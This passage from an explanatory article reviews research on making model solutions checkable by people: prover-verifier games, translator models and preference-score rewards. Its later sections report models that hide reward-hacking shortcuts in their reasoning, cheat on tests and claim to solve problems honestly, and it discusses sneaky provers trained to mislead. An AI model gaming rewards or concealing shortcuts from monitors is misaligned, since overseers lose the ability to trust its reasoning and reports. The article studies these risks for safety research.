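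But the wrong solutions in that study were unintended errors by the helpful prover. According to the paper's abstract, people also got worse at judging sneaky solutions as training went on, but that result comes from an earlier pilot that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. Only ten contractors took part, with a minute per solution. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could have caused the decline, or practice could have hidden a larger one. In the same pilot, human accuracy did not improve significantly when the prover was rewarded only for the verifier's score, without any check of the answer.

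The good result for helpful solutions doesn't depend on the pilot. But without a sound test of sneaky solutions, it's unclear how well people would cope with model output designed to mislead them.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover never became as accurate as the model trained only on correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60% and the other model's at about 80%.

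Losing some accuracy may still be worthwhile if people have to decide which answers to use. Suppose, with invented acceptance rates, that readers accept 70% of the more accurate model's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, but 90% and 20% for the more readable model. Out of 1,000 answers from each, they would accept 560 of the first model's 800 right answers and 100 of its 200 wrong ones, compared with 540 of the second model's 600 right answers and 80 of its 400 wrong ones. With the more readable model, they would accept almost as many right answers and fewer wrong ones. Someone who has a reliable checker and doesn't need to read the solutions would do better with the more accurate model.

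Some of the loss in accuracy may come from the training method rather than from readability itself. The helpful and sneaky provers are the same network with different prompts, and the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, perhaps because training the sneaky role pushed the shared parameters towards wrong answers. The model also had to use the same text to work out its answer and to explain it. Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to solve the problem in whatever way works best and another to turn the result into something people can check.

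### Training a translator

Kim and Lee used separate models for correctness and ease of checking. They trained a solver on right answers alone, left it unchanged, and then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions for a small verifier. Like Zhu and colleagues' rephrasing methods, this changes the justification but not the answer.

The translator also has two roles. In the faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong, and present it convincingly. In the sneaky role, it is given the right answer and must argue for a different one. Completeness now applies only when the solver's answer is right, because the translator doesn't cause the solver's mistakes. Kim and Lee proved that in an ideal version of this game, the stable outcomes are exactly those in which the translator is faithful and both conditions hold. The proof assumes perfect players,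 so it doesn't guarantee that training will reach such an outcome.

They used Llama-2-7B for the solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, and tested on 1,024 grade-school problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained on correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, changing only about two answers in the whole test, so making the solutions easier to check barely reduced accuracy in this experiment.

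The comparison with ordinary training is less informative than it looks, because the translator starts from a finished solution, while the ordinary prover had to write a checkable proof without any reasoning first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the prover's low score. Their evidence on readability is also limited. They observed that translations generally became shorter and better structured over two rounds, but they didn't test whether people could judge them more accurately.

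Such a test is needed mainly because of wrong answers. The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and a faithful translator has to write those answers up too. Kim and Lee tried to discourage persuasive errors by reversing the reward when the solver is wrong, so that the most convincing translation gets a lower reward than a slightly convincing one. But every translation with a below-average verifier score gets −2. The program compares four translations at a time and scales their scores to a standard deviation of 1, so none can be more than about 1.7 above average. Even the most convincing translation of a wrong answer therefore gets no lower than about −1.7, which is still better than −2. On balance, training still favours convincing write-ups of wrong answers over unconvincing ones. Measuring accuracy can't detect this problem, because the answer is the same in both.

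### Adding a preference score

A simpler idea is to keep the correctness reward and add a learned score for the quality of the response. If the two scores are r_c and r_p, both between 0 and 1, the combined reward might be

$$R = \alpha\,r_c + (1-\alpha)\,r_p$$

The most attractive wrong response earns 1 − α, and the least attractive correct one earns α. A correct response therefore always earns more than a wrong one only if α is above 0.5.

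Peng and colleagues gave equal weight to a preference score and to their checks of facts and instructions. When they picked training examples from a model's own responses by preference alone, accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 54.8% to 51.6%. Adding the checks raised it to 55.3% without making the responses less appealing to the judge on MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations out of 10. The MT-Bench score was 6.1 with the checks and 6.0 without. With a second set of examples, written by other models, the checks again raised TriviaQA accuracy, from 52.5% to 55.1%, but lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.0 to 5.8.

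Other researchers make correctness take priority by design. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, rank a group of G responses by correctness first, and use the preference score only to order responses that are equally correct. A response in position ρ gets the advantage

$$A = 2 - \frac{4(\rho - 1)}{G - 1}$$

In one example, the response with the highest preference score out of six is wrong. Ranking by preference alone would give it +2, but this method ranks three correct responses above it, so it gets −0.4. On judging the risk of bias in clinical trials, the method averaged 59.5% accuracy, compared with 57.7% for the correctness reward and 54.7% for the preference score. On medical exam questions, it reached 65.2%, compared with 62.7% for the correctness reward, while training on the preference score alone produced unusable output.

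*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) instead gives separate ranges of reward to responses that a checker accepts and those it rejects, and uses a reward model to place each response within its range. On mathematics problems with hard-to-check answers, a four-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 66.3%, compared with 57.1% using the checker alone and 54.6% using the reward model alone.

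On hard problems, where people most need to notice errors, both methods can reward wrong answers that people find attractive. If every response in a group is wrong, only the preference score distinguishes them. Under Pronesti and colleagues' rule, the wrong response with the highest preference score then gets +2, the same as the best correct response in any other group. Tao and colleagues' method keeps the rewards for rejected responses close together, but if training divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, the small differences become large.

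Rejected responses are still worth scoring because many of them may be right. Tao and colleagues tested the checker they used in training on 750 responses to hard-to-check problems, and it accepted only 38.6% of the right answers. Their figures imply that about 40% of the responses it rejected were right. A reward model can accept some of these right answers, but theirs also accepted between 18% and 46% of the wrong ones, depending on the threshold. Where the checker is reliable, developers could avoid this problem by using the preference score only for right answers, as Kirchner and colleagues' correctness-first reward did for the helpful prover.

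*Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) uses a rule-based check where answers can be verified and a reward model for open-ended requests. This avoids conflict between the two scores but does not make verifiable answers easier to read.

The published gains are in accuracy and automatic scores. They don't show whether people would recognise more right answers or accept more wrong ones, and scores from learned reward models may predict neither well. Tao and colleagues used a reward model that specialises in mathematics, and most such models learn from problems with checkable answers, so it is closer to a flexible correctness check than to a measure of what hurried readers approve of.

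### Changing the words without changing the behaviour

The strongest reason for caution about all these methods is that a model can change what it writes without changing what it does. Google's data from one small training run, separate from any production model, show how this can happen. Google analysed the run to estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning. The data concern shortcuts, which are ways of earning the reward without properly doing the task.

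*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If shortcuts increased by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model took without mentioning them would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a large apparent improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, these words stayed about as common throughout, which is good evidence that training on the reasoning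 caused the change.

In Google's run, the reward depended partly on what the reasoning said, so the model could benefit from not mentioning a shortcut. In checkability training, by contrast, the helpful prover is penalized for a wrong answer even if it leaves out the faulty step, because the program compares its answer with a known one. The verifier was also trained on many wrong solutions with well-hidden flaws.

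This protection covers only the correctness of the answer. A model that took a right answer from a leaked answer key and then wrote a tidy derivation would earn the full reward, and readers could confirm that the answer was right without learning where it came from. In programming, a model that cheated on the tests would count as correct, and a reward for convincing explanations would then encourage it to describe the cheating as a real solution.

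Other training pressures besides direct grading can also have this effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, which uses open models to repeat Anthropic's experiments on cheating, describes runs with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The models learned to cheat while writing in their reasoning that they were really solving the problem. This may be because honest-sounding reasoning was closer to what the starting model would have written, so it received a smaller penalty.

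The risk depends on which text the reward applies to. Kirchner and colleagues graded a solution that was also the model's reasoning, and warn that such pressure might make a model better at hiding its intentions. The preference score in *G3PO* rates the reasoning steps, and the extra rewards that Yu and colleagues tried also apply directly to the reasoning. With a translator, the reward for clarity applies to a separate text, much as DeepSeek applied its helpfulness reward only to R1's final summary. The solver is then not rewarded for making its reasoning look better than it is, but the translation may have little to do with how the solver found the answer. Finding that out would still require reading the solver's own reasoning, however hard it is to follow.
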